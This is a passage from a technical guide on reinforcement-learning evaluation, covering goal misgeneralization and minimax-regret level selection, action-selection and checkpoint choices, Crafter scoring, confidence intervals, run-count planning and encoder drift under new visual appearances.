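The CoinRun result suggests that including some training levels where the two features do not coincide could remedy the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this works, comparing the intended goal with a look-alike goal, such as reaching the end of the level instead of the coin.

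A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the look-alike goal is also optimal for the intended one. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the look-alike goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than a chosen amount C below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the evaluation.

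Their first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the look-alike goal in every level and lose more than βC in the evaluation.

The argument is short. Take a policy that pursues the look-alike goal everywhere and, in each distinguishing level, does so in a way that costs more than C. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so in training

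average loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

The policy therefore performs well enough that training could produce it. In the evaluation, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC. The earlier agent that failed in every blue forest fits this pattern, since it lost only 1% of the best return in training.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. The intended goal may be easier for the network to learn. Raising α above ε does not guarantee success either. If the look-alike policy loses an average of c in distinguishing levels, its training loss is αc, and training is certain to rule it out only if αc is greater than ε. When the cheese is near the corner, c is small, so even a large share of such levels may not be enough.

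An experimenter can estimate αc by training some agents only on levels where the features coincide, then scoring them on the full mix of training levels. If these agents follow the look-alike goal but score about as well as agents trained on the full mix, training on that mix does little to favor the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training on a fixed mix began to work.

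| Game | Intended goal | Look-alike goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese placed anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

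Below these shares, the agents still played well in non-distinguishing levels and did well at the look-alike goal in distinguishing ones, so they had not lost their skill. Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents with a share of 0.1% gradually learned the intended goal when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods described below.

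These thresholds vary too much to serve as a general rule. In CoinRun, 2% exceptions were enough. Outside games, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents learned to use a search tool in response to an irrelevant cue in the prompt. They mostly did not learn this when 70% or less of the training examples fitted the pattern, but they did at 80% or more, so 20% exceptions were too few.

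### Why minimax regret gives a guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem concerns a different training objective, based on regret. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best achievable return V there and the policy's own return:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

Ordinary training minimises average regret on a fixed mix of levels, while *minimax regret* training minimises it on the worst mix an adversary could choose. Under the theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has a return within ε of the best possible on every evaluation mix the adversary could have chosen, regardless of the share α.

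The proof relies on the fact that a policy's regret on the evaluation mix can't exceed its regret on the worst mix. If the agent can see everything about the level, some policy plays every level optimally and has no regret on any of them. In that case the minimum worst-case regret is 0, so a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the evaluation mix.

The guarantee weakens if the agent sees only part of the level. Suppose the layout of some levels is so hard to infer that every policy has a regret of at least 0.2 on some mix of them. Reducing regret below 0.2 on easier mixes then does not improve the objective. This matters in a game like Crafter, where the agent sees only a small part of the map at a time.

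Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels where the agent scores worst, and the adversary mostly chose mazes where the cheese was out of reach. Such mazes made up about 80% of its stored levels for most training mixes, but only about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels that the generator produced. The agent learns nothing from these mazes. No policy could do better on them, so their regret is zero, and an adversary that maximises regret avoids them.

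### Selecting levels by their regret

In practice, a program searches for high-regret levels while the agent trains. One method, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the training mix, lets the agent play them, estimates the agent's regret and saves the levels where regret is highest. The agent then learns only from levels in the store.

An agent that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere within reach. The store therefore fills with levels where the cheese is away from the corner, and these make up a much larger share of training than of the original mix. Another method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse, so a single rare level can produce many similar ones.

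In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret values worked well in all three games at every share above zero, even 0.001%, but took roughly twice the training time.

Selection fails if the program hardly ever finds a distinguishing level. If the share of distinguishing levels is 0.001%, a program that draws levels in batches of 256 finds one about every 390 batches, and if the share is zero, it never finds any. ACCEL could succeed even when the share was zero, but only if the experimenters let it alter levels in ways that could make them distinguishing, for instance by moving the cheese.

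It can also fail if the regret estimates are wrong. The exact values came from a program that solved each maze, which is impractical in most games. The practical estimate is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its current average return there. If the agent has never played a level well, this estimate is too low. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by luck. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

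SFL, another method of choosing levels, has a similar weakness. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that SFL rates a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level the agent always fails is rated zero, even if it is solvable. An agent that always follows the wrong feature would fail the levels it most needs to train on, and SFL would leave them out.

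*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the agent can solve every solvable level once it and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing only its own strategy. Real training may stop well short of equilibrium.

All these methods also need the correct reward in the distinguishing levels. Before adding mazes with a yellow gem and a red line to training, the experimenter must decide which object should earn the reward.

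### What carries over to textures

The theorems depend only on levels and returns, so they also apply to games played from images, but the thresholds may not. The agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues receive separate grids of yes-or-no values for walls, the mouse, cheese and so on, so they never have to recognise cheese from its pixels. An agent that plays from images must also learn what a rare texture looks like, which could raise the share it needs. The 2% in CoinRun, which agents play from images, shows that the share can still be small.

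In the Cheese on a Dish experiment, the experimenters marked the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they used a single grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small values of α. With more copies, ordinary training was much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. A bright colour or a texture that covers much of the screen might have a similar effect, and training would then need more levels that contradict that cue.

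The share α is easy to count if each episode uses one texture throughout. If 1% of forests are blue and the agent cuts down only red trees, it fails in 1% of levels. CrafterOODapp, however, mixes variants within each map. Even in its 97/1/1/1 mix, nearly every map contains a rare tree, so counting maps would put α near 1, even though ignoring those trees barely lowers the agent's return. αc is a better guide than the number of maps with a rare tree, because losing 0.5% of the return on every map lowers the average return as much as losing half of it on 1% of maps.

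Mixing variants within maps would also make regret-based selection less useful, because ignoring rare trees would cause a similarly small regret on almost every map. If the generator varied the mix from map to map, some maps would have mostly rare variants, and the program could find these and train on them more often. It would still need a good estimate of the best possible return on each map, which is much harder to calculate in Crafter than in a small maze.

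## Running the evaluation and computing the gap

Two experimenters can evaluate the same agent on the same levels and report very different gaps if they choose its actions differently, score it at different points in training, or use different measures. Each experimenter needs to make these choices the same way for the training mix and the evaluation mix, because a difference in method can itself create a gap.

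### Sampling actions or taking the most probable one

A policy trained with PPO gives a probability for each action. At test time, an experimenter can sample actions from these probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable action (greedy evaluation). The two methods usually choose the same action if the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, but otherwise they can lead to very different behaviour.

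The forest agent swings its axe with probability 0.40 in front of a blue tree. Suppose it stands still otherwise. With sampling, it has a 92% chance of swinging within five steps. With greedy evaluation, it stands still until the episode ends. In front of a red tree, it swings almost immediately under either rule, so the gap is small with sampling and very large with greedy evaluation.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares the rules on eight Procgen games. For each game, Keshari used PPO to train six agents, three with each of two encoders, for 8 million steps on 200 levels. Every agent then played 384 episodes under each rule on the training levels and another 384 on 100 held-out levels. The *random floor* is the score of an agent that picked actions uniformly at random on the same draws of levels. The table shows the held-out scores.

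| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times the floor with sampling and about half the floor with greedy evaluation, a pattern that held in all six runs. But greedy evaluation did better in all six Fruitbot runs and in five of the Bossfight runs. Therefore, no correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other.

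A greedy agent can do worse than a random one if it gets stuck, because it repeats the same failing action while a random agent would eventually get out by chance. Another possible cause is specific to Procgen, which offers 15 actions in every game although many of them have the same effect. If an agent gives moving left a 60% probability, split evenly across three equivalent actions, each gets 20%, and the greedy choice is a different action with 25%. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the choice on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but both scores stayed below the floor. Getting stuck is therefore the more likely cause, though no experiment has isolated it.

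The rule also changes the gap between training and held-out levels. In Miner the gap is 1.55 with sampling and 0.61 with greedy evaluation, and in Heist it is 1.54 and 0.71. The greedy scores in Heist are worse than random play on both training and held-out levels.

Keshari also examined the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them evaluate on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents. In nine, the evaluation code does not explicitly choose sampling but inherits it from a default or from the training loop. The audit found no project that used different procedures for training and held-out levels, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. Readers may still have to check a paper's code to find out how it selected actions.

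Whether the agent samples its actions or chooses them greedily could affect the score on one mix of appearances and not on the other. An agent may be confident with the appearances it knows and uncertain with the rest, in which case the two rules lead to similar play on the training mix but different play on the evaluation mix. Sampling is the natural default for PPO because it tests the policy that training produced, and a greedy score can be reported next to it. For agents like DQN, which learn the value of each action, the greedy choice is the trained policy.

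### Which checkpoint to score

Agents improve unevenly, so a score also depends on which checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) the experimenter tests. In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent every 300 updates, about five times in all, and kept each run's best value on each measure. They kept the best values because performance on a new appearance can peak at different times in different runs, and because they wanted to know how far a method could reduce the gap in principle.

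KAGE-Bench's evaluation scores are optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint, and the highest of several noisy measurements is too high on average. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.50 at all five checkpoints. An estimate from 128 episodes has a standard error of about 0.044, so the highest of the five will average about 0.55. Real changes between checkpoints add to this. The experimenter also picks the best checkpoint using the evaluation mix, which nobody could do for an agent that faces a new appearance without warning.

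Taking the maximum separately on each configuration can also combine scores from different moments. Here is an invented example:

| Checkpoint | Success, training mix | Success, evaluation mix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Final | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Maximum of each column | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

No version of this agent has a gap of 0.4. The final version performs much worse on new visual appearances than the maximum suggests.

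Mixing the two conventions can reverse a comparison between methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined CURL and DER, two methods for learning Atari games from little play. CURL's published scores relied on a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training, and CURL appeared to be better. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER scored far above CURL's published results.

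A fixed final checkpoint avoids this selection, but it can be a noisy measure of how well an agent usually plays. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured how much each agent's score varied over its last 20 checkpoints. The typical standard deviation was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for two versions of DQN on two tasks, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. The paper therefore scores each run by an average over its last checkpoints.

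That is a good rule for appearance tests too, provided the experimenter fixes the number of checkpoints in advance. An experimenter who wants to select a checkpoint can use the training mix or a third mix set aside for selection. The maximum on the evaluation mix is still useful if it is labeled as a best case.

A similar mismatch is easy to create in Crafter. Hafner defines the standard success rates over all episodes of the million training steps, including the early ones, when the agent plays poorly. An experimenter who compared a training-mix score computed this way with the finished agent's evaluation-mix score would understate the gap, because those early episodes would lower only the training-mix score. Six of the projects in Keshari's audit also report running averages from the training period. They do this for both training and held-out levels, so their gaps are fair comparisons,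 but the scores average over several versions of the agent.

### Return, distance and success

KAGE-Bench reports distance, success and return for every agent, and the same visual change can affect these measures very differently. When Cherepanov and colleagues added filters to the image, average distance fell by only 11.7%, while the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11. An agent that pauses a few times still covers most of the course but falls short of the distance required for success. With random colour jitter, average distance rose slightly, from 407 to 421, while the success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.07.

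A high success rate also doesn't show that an agent is using the image. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a fixed policy that holds down right and jump at every step and never looks at the image. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, which is better than the trained agents' average on changed appearances in five of the six suites. Its return was about −5,000, because each jump incurred a penalty of 10 and it jumped on all 500 steps. The trained agents' average returns on changed appearances were between about −280 and −936. A random agent had a higher return than the fixed policy, at −3,892, but never succeeded.

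The most useful measure depends on what the agent is for, but one measure is rarely enough. Distance or another measure of partial progress shows whether the agent can still move through the game. Success shows whether it finishes the task, and return also includes penalties for how it plays. Percentages suit gaps in distance and success, but the plain difference is better for return, because percentages make little sense when a return can be negative or close to zero.

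### The Crafter score

Hafner's formula for the Crafter score, the logarithmic average of the 22 success rates, is

S = exp( (1/22) Σ_i ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

where s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Adding 1 to each rate keeps the logarithm finite when a rate is zero, and subtracting 1 at the end gives a score of 0 to an agent that never unlocks anything. The formula printed by Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, the longer account of the CrafterOODapp experiment, leaves out the final −1. Anyone who follows that version will get scores exactly 1 too high. The gap between two such scores is unaffected, but percentage losses and comparisons with other papers will be wrong.

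The formula makes it easy to work out how much a single achievement matters. When one success rate changes, the score plus one is multiplied by the ratio of the new and old values of 1 + s_i, raised to the power 1/22:

- If an achievement falls from 90% to 45%, the factor is (46/91)^(1/22) = 0.97, a loss of about 3%.
- If an achievement falls from 5% to 0%, the factor is (1/6)^(1/22) = 0.92, a loss of about 8%.

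For an agent with a score of 10, these changes lower the score by about 0.3 and 0.9 points. Losing a skill the agent showed in one episode out of 20 therefore lowers the score more than twice as much as showing a nearly constant skill half as often.

This makes a drop in the score hard to interpret. When PPO-CNN trained on a single variant of each object, its score fell from 10.5 on that variant to 7.3 on the other three. This drop could come from the success rates of four achievements falling from 5% to 0%, or from those of about ten achievements falling from 90% to 45%. The agent would play almost as before in the first case, but would have lost much of its basic competence in the second. Reporting all 22 success rates for both mixes would show which case is closer to what happened.

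Agents can rank differently by return than by score. In Hafner's experiments, an agent called Rainbow had a higher average return than PPO (5.0 versus 4.2) but a lower score (4.3 versus 4.6). According to the game's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, researchers should report success rates and the score instead of the reward.

The number of test episodes also affects the score. Suppose an agent unlocks an achievement in 1% of episodes. In a 20-episode test, it will usually not unlock it at all, and a single success counts as 5%. Because the logarithm flattens out at higher values, the occasional successes do not fully make up for the zeros. On average, the score plus one comes out about 1.6% too low for each such achievement. If the training-mix score came from thousands of episodes and the evaluation-mix score from 20, this alone would create a gap. Both mixes therefore need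 the same number of episodes.

### Comparing the scores with random play

The gap is a poor measure of generalisation if the agent has no skill to transfer. In Heist, where an episode pays 10 or nothing, Keshari's sampled agents completed about 29% of held-out levels and the random agent about 32%, a difference well within the noise. Three of the games also had longer training, to 25 million steps. In Heist, the score on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94 while the held-out score stayed around the random agent's level, so the gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94.

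These results come from weakly trained agents. Procgen's easy mode normally uses 25 million steps, and Keshari's 8-million-step agents averaged 0.19 on held-out levels, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable score. These agents trained on 16 parallel copies of the game, which may have slowed learning. The longer runs used 256 copies, so the two sets of runs differed in more than the number of steps. The study covers half of Procgen's games and one training method. A well-trained agent is likely to be more decisive, which would make the action rule matter less. But the problem in Heist persisted at 25 million steps, where greedy play on held-out levels was still worse than random.

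The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, is a poor substitute for the floor. With Keshari's thresholds, high entropy flagged six of the eight games as possibly unfinished, but in four of those six the sampled agents were clearly better than random. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy was harmless because it came from choosing among actions that do the same thing.

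The floor also provides a check on the experiment itself. A random agent picks each of the game's |A| actions with probability 1/|A| whatever the image shows. Its induced state policy, the average over all images that the game might draw in state s, is therefore

π_ξ(a | s) = average of 1/|A| = 1/|A|

A random agent's actions do not depend on the appearance ξ, so if the hidden states, the transition rule and the rewards are the same in both mixes, its average score must also be the same. A difference beyond sampling error means that something other than appearance has changed, such as the level seeds, the number of objects or a setting that affects gravity.

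An experimenter can remove nearly all the noise from this check by giving the random agent the same level seeds and the same sequence of actions in both mixes. Each episode should then end with exactly the same return in both. This works only if the program picks colours from a separate stream of random numbers. Crafter uses one seed for everything random in an episode. If the code also drew colours from that seed's stream, a change in the number of colour draws could shift every later draw and produce a different map.

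The check can miss problems. A random agent almost never reaches Crafter's diamonds, so its score would not reveal a change in how mining them works. In KAGE-Bench its success rate is zero, so only its return or distance is informative. Any policy that ignores the image can serve as a probe, and one that gets further into the game, such as the run-and-jump policy, will catch more. None of these policies can detect a filter that hides something a player needs to see, because their actions don't depend on the image.

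When the two sets contain different levels, the floors may legitimately differ, and the experimenter can subtract each from the matching score:

floor-adjusted gap = (training score − training floor) − (evaluation score − evaluation floor)

For Heist at 8 million steps, this is (4.42 − 3.54) − (2.88 − 3.15) = 1.15, instead of 1.54. In a purely visual test, the floors cancel and the gap stays the same, but subtracting the floor still changes the percentage loss. PPO-CNN's fall from 10.5 to 7.3 in Crafter is 30% of its original score, but 36% of its original lead over the random agent's 1.6.

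Beating a random agent is a low bar. The Procgen benchmark's lower reference is an agent trained without seeing the image, which can still learn that moving right usually earns reward. This blind agent scores 5 in CoinRun, so Keshari's sampled score of 5.72 is well above the random-play floor of 3.28 but only slightly better than playing blind. Training a blind agent takes more work than measuring random play, but comparing against it shows how much of a score comes from using the image.

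### Comparing with an agent that knows the new looks

A score can also drop because the evaluation mix is harder to learn, whatever the agent saw in training. Comparing the agent with a *reference agent* helps separate this from the effect of unfamiliarity. The reference agent uses the same network and training method but has trained on the evaluation variants. In CrafterOODapp, PPO-CNN agents trained equally on all four variants can serve as the reference. They scored 9.2 on the evaluation mix, while the agents trained on one variant scored 7.3.

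| Comparison | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gap | 10.5 − 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Missing exposure to the evaluation variants | 9.2 − 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Remainder | 10.5 − 9.2 | 1.3 |

About 1.9 of the 3.2 points therefore come from lack of exposure. Variants 2 to 4 do not seem harder in themselves, so the rest is probably because the reference agents had to learn more appearances in the same million steps.

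The difference of 1.9 is fairly secure given the variation between runs. Stanić and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 for the reference agents and 0.5 for the others, with ten runs of each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.7²/10 + 0.5²/10) = 0.27, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.5. The remainder of 1.3 has an interval of about 0.7 to 1.9. These intervals cover only the variation between runs, not the possibility, raised earlier, that someone copied PPO-CNN's results from one row of the table to another.

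The same calculation gives different results for other agents. LSTM-CNN, the version with memory, fell from 10.7 to 5.8, and its reference agents scored 11.0, so missing exposure accounts for the whole drop. In this longer account, Stanić and colleagues use the name OC-SA for the object-centric agent with self-attention, which appeared earlier as PPO-SA. Its gap is 3.1, almost the same as PPO-CNN's, and missing exposure accounts for 1.7 points of it.

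The result also depends on the choice of reference. PPO-CNN agents trained with 52% of variant 1 and 16% of each other variant scored 10.0 on the evaluation mix. Using them as the reference would raise the gap attributed to missing exposure from 1.9 points to 2.7. An experimenter who picked the best-scoring reference afterwards would tend to overstate the effect, so the plan should specify the reference in advance. Agents trained on the evaluation mix itself would be the cleanest reference, but this experiment included none.

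### What the uncertainty should describe

A claim about a training method needs an interval computed across training runs, because more episodes with one agent don't measure how much results vary between runs. Keshari averages repeated evaluations of the same agent rather than counting them as separate runs.

Both scores in a gap come from the same agents, so the experimenter can compute the gap for each run and then an interval for the average gap. The standard deviations of the two scores are not enough to calculate that interval. PPO-CNN's are 0.6 on the training variant and 0.5 on the other three, so the standard deviation of its gaps could be as small as 0.1 if the agents that score best on the training variant also score best on the others, or as large as 1.1 if the order is reversed. Publishing the scores of every run would let readers calculate the standard deviation of the gaps.

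To compare two methods, Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference between their scores instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* goes further by starting run i of every method from the same random seed, then averaging the 50 differences between matching runs.

Two kinds of confidence interval are common. The Student's t interval is the average score plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across n runs and t is 2.26 for ten runs at 95% confidence. It assumes that the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For a bootstrap interval, a program draws n runs at random from the n available, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This method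 doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default and the t interval when the scores fit its assumptions. KAGE-Bench shows why it is worth looking at the scores first. Agents trained on black backgrounds had an average training success rate of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.10. Nine runs that always succeed and one that never does would give exactly these figures. The t interval would then run from 0.67 to 1.13, although a success rate cannot exceed 1, while the bootstrap would give 0.70 to 1.00. A plot with one point per run would make such a failed run obvious.

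The bootstrap works less well with few runs. Three runs can produce only ten different resamples, and Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with that few. If there are ten runs and all succeed, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions, handles this case better, giving 72% to 100%.

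Agarwal and colleagues also recommend summarising a benchmark by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, because a few extreme results can't dominate it. This is useful for comparing methods across many games, but it can hide the failures that an appearance test is meant to find. If eight of ten runs score 9 on blue trees and two score 0, the mean is 7.2 but the interquartile mean is 9.

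### How many training runs to plan for

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference and on how much runs vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already had their main training, works this out for success rates with σ = 0.05. A difference of 5 percentage points needs 16 runs per method, 3 points need 44 and 2 points need 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

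In CrafterOODapp, σ is around 0.7, so ten runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of about 0.9 points. That is sufficient for the 1.9 points attributed to missing exposure, but detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take about 31 runs per agent.

A small pilot can give a misleading estimate of σ. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three scores happened to be similar. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30% after 20 runs, because the agent occasionally failed to learn at all. Five runs are therefore the minimum for a rough estimate, and ten or more are better when some runs fail.

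Testing many appearances also produces false alarms. With 34 pairs and a 5% significance level, an experimenter would expect one or two "significant" gaps even if appearance had no effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Keshari used Holm's method, which is less strict. With eight games, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on.

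Seemingly minor choices can affect whether a result is statistically significant. Procgen draws a different set of test levels each time unless the experimenter fixes the seed. When Keshari compared the two encoders' held-out scores in Heist on three such draws, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 for the same trained agents. Fixing the level seeds, action rule, checkpoint and statistical test before seeing any results prevents an experimenter from choosing among such results.

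A test with few runs can miss a large gap, so a p-value above 0.05 does not establish that an agent copes with a new appearance. To claim that there is no meaningful gap, the experimenter has to set a margin for a negligible gap in advance and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Keshari applied this test to the Heist agents, with a margin of about 0.3 points on either side of the random floor. Their average was 0.27 points below the floor, with a 95% interval from 0.86 below to 0.31 above, so the data showed neither that the agents differed from random play nor that they matched it.

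## Finding out why the score dropped

An agent trained among red trees may stand still in front of a blue one for several reasons. The encoder may produce nearly the same vector for the blue tree as for empty grass, so the rest of the policy has no information about the tree. The vector may instead contain that information but differ from anything the policy acted on in training. Or the agent may have relied on an incidental cue, such as a patch of shade under each red tree, that the blue trees lack.

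### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter can train a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors alone to tell whether a blue tree is in front of the player. Keeping the encoder fixed and retraining the rest of the policy on blue trees also helps. The experimenter can check for an incidental cue by leaving the trees red and removing the shade.

| Explanation | Can a classifier find blue trees in the vectors? | Does retraining only the policy help? | Does removing the shade under red trees lower the score? |
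|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the tree | No | No | No |
| The policy has never acted on such vectors | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent relied on the shade | Either | Only if the vectors contain the tree | Yes |

The classifier has to learn from images of blue trees. If it learned from red ones, it might fail on blue ones only because their vectors are different, which is the same problem the policy has.

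The explanations can overlap. An encoder that finds trees only by their redness relies on an incidental cue, and it also fails to detect the blue tree. The agents that seemed to find a yellow goal through a single colour channel may have had this problem.

### How new looks move the encoder's vectors

Zelezetsky and colleagues examined the vectors directly. They trained an agent in LSP-Env, their side-scrolling platformer, and froze its encoder, which turns each image into 256 numbers. In one set of images, they varied the player's position and the terrain but kept the visual appearance used in training. In another, they kept the hidden state fixed and varied the background, the player's appearance or a group of moving shapes that resemble the player.

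They described the movement with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The calculation subtracts the average training vector z̄ from each training vector z and forms the covariance matrix

C = average of (z − z̄)(z − z̄)ᵀ

The principal components v_1, v_2 and so on are perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that satisfy

C v_i = λ_i v_i

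where λ_i is the variance of the training vectors along v_i. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to those before it. In LSP-Env, the first component accounted for about 60% of the training variance and the first ten for more than 88%.

A new look moves the average vector by some amount Δμ_i along each component. The share of this mean shift in the first ten components is

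E = (Δμ_1² + … + Δμ_10²) / (Δμ_1² + … + Δμ_256²)

The last column of the table, √(1 − E), gives the length of the remaining shift as a percentage of the whole.

| What changed | Share of squared mean shift in the first ten components | Length of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 87.5% | 35% |
| Lookalike shapes | 96.1% | 20% |
| Player's appearance | 85.2% | 38% |

Most of the shift therefore follows directions that already varied a lot in training, although squaring makes the concentration look stronger than it is.

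The vectors from the changed images also varied in much the same directions as those from the original images. Zelezetsky and colleagues computed the principal components of both sets of vectors, took the first 100 from each and measured how well the two groups lined up. A cosine of 1 means both groups contain the same direction. The cosine was 1.0 for the best-aligned pair of directions and about 0.995 for the 31st. Two random groups of 100 directions in a 256-dimensional space would give about 0.98 for the best-aligned pair and 0.77 for the 31st.

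The same pattern appeared in five Procgen games: Bigfish, Dodgeball, Heist, Jumper and Plunder. The evaluation there used new levels, so the layout changed along with the images.

The pattern did not hold under harsher changes. Inverting every colour, or changing the background, lookalike shapes and player together, made the vectors vary in directions that had hardly mattered in training. A new background alone altered about 90% of the picture without adding such directions, so the amount of the picture that changes does not explain this.

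The share of the mean shift that fell within the leading components also depended on the type of encoder. In two simulated control tasks with real videos as backgrounds, the first ten components of an encoder trained on the task contained about 94% to 98% of the mean shift, even with the hardest videos. With DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder not trained on these tasks, more of the shift fell outside the leading components as the videos became more disruptive.

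### What the drift leaves unproved

For mild changes, these results favour the explanation that the policy has never acted on such vectors. The encoder responds to the new look mostly along directions the policy already receives, so the policy gets familiar kinds of variation in unfamiliar amounts or combinations. Consistent with this account, a training method that adds noise along these directions also improved scores on new looks.

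However, part of the measured shift may not come from appearance. The training average covers many positions, while the evaluation average comes from a fixed hidden state. Even with the original background, the two averages would differ unless that state's vector happened to equal the training average. The difference would tend to follow the leading components, because changes of state produced most of the variance in training. Rendering the same states in both appearances would remove this problem.

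The fixed state also makes another reported figure uninformative. At least 99% of the squared change in variance fell in the first ten components, but the training variances reported for LSP-Env would produce this result even if the evaluation vectors did not vary.

Movement along familiar directions also doesn't show that the vector still contains information about the tree. If the encoder gave a blue tree the vector for grass, the vector would still move along familiar directions, but retraining the policy alone could not recover the information that a tree was there.

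Even if larger drift accompanied lower scores across many backgrounds, the drift might not be the cause. The policy's only input is the vector, so some change in the vector must cause the new behaviour, but it need not be the largest change. A new background could move the vector a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the policy's actions, while a small movement in another direction stops the policy from detecting the tree.

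A sensitivity test by Zelezetsky and colleagues gives some reason for caution. In the five Procgen games, they moved the vector by 0.9 standard deviations along the first component and measured how much the action probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was between 0.005 and 0.017 in four games and 0.062 in Heist. By a standard inequality, the probability of any given action changed by at most about 9 percentage points on average in the four games and 18 in Heist. For comparison, changes in visual appearance in LSP-Env shifted the leading components by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. Small changes in behaviour can still add up over an episode, and other components may matter more.

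A more direct test is to take the vector for a blue tree and replace only its first ten components with those from the same scene when the tree is red. If the agent now swings its axe, the shift in those components caused the failure.

### A bound based on distance

A small enough drift does guarantee a small gap, under certain conditions. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on the gap from the distance between the vectors for the same state in its old and new looks. Suppose this distance is never more than ϱ:

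‖f(o′) − f(o)‖ ≤ ϱ

Here o and o′ are the old and new images, and f is the encoder. Suppose also that a change of 1 in the vector changes the action by at most L_π, and a change of 1 in the action changes the reward by at most L_r. The new look can then change the reward at each step by at most L_r L_π ϱ. Adding up the discounted steps from 0 to T gives

gap ≤ L_r L_π ϱ × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ)

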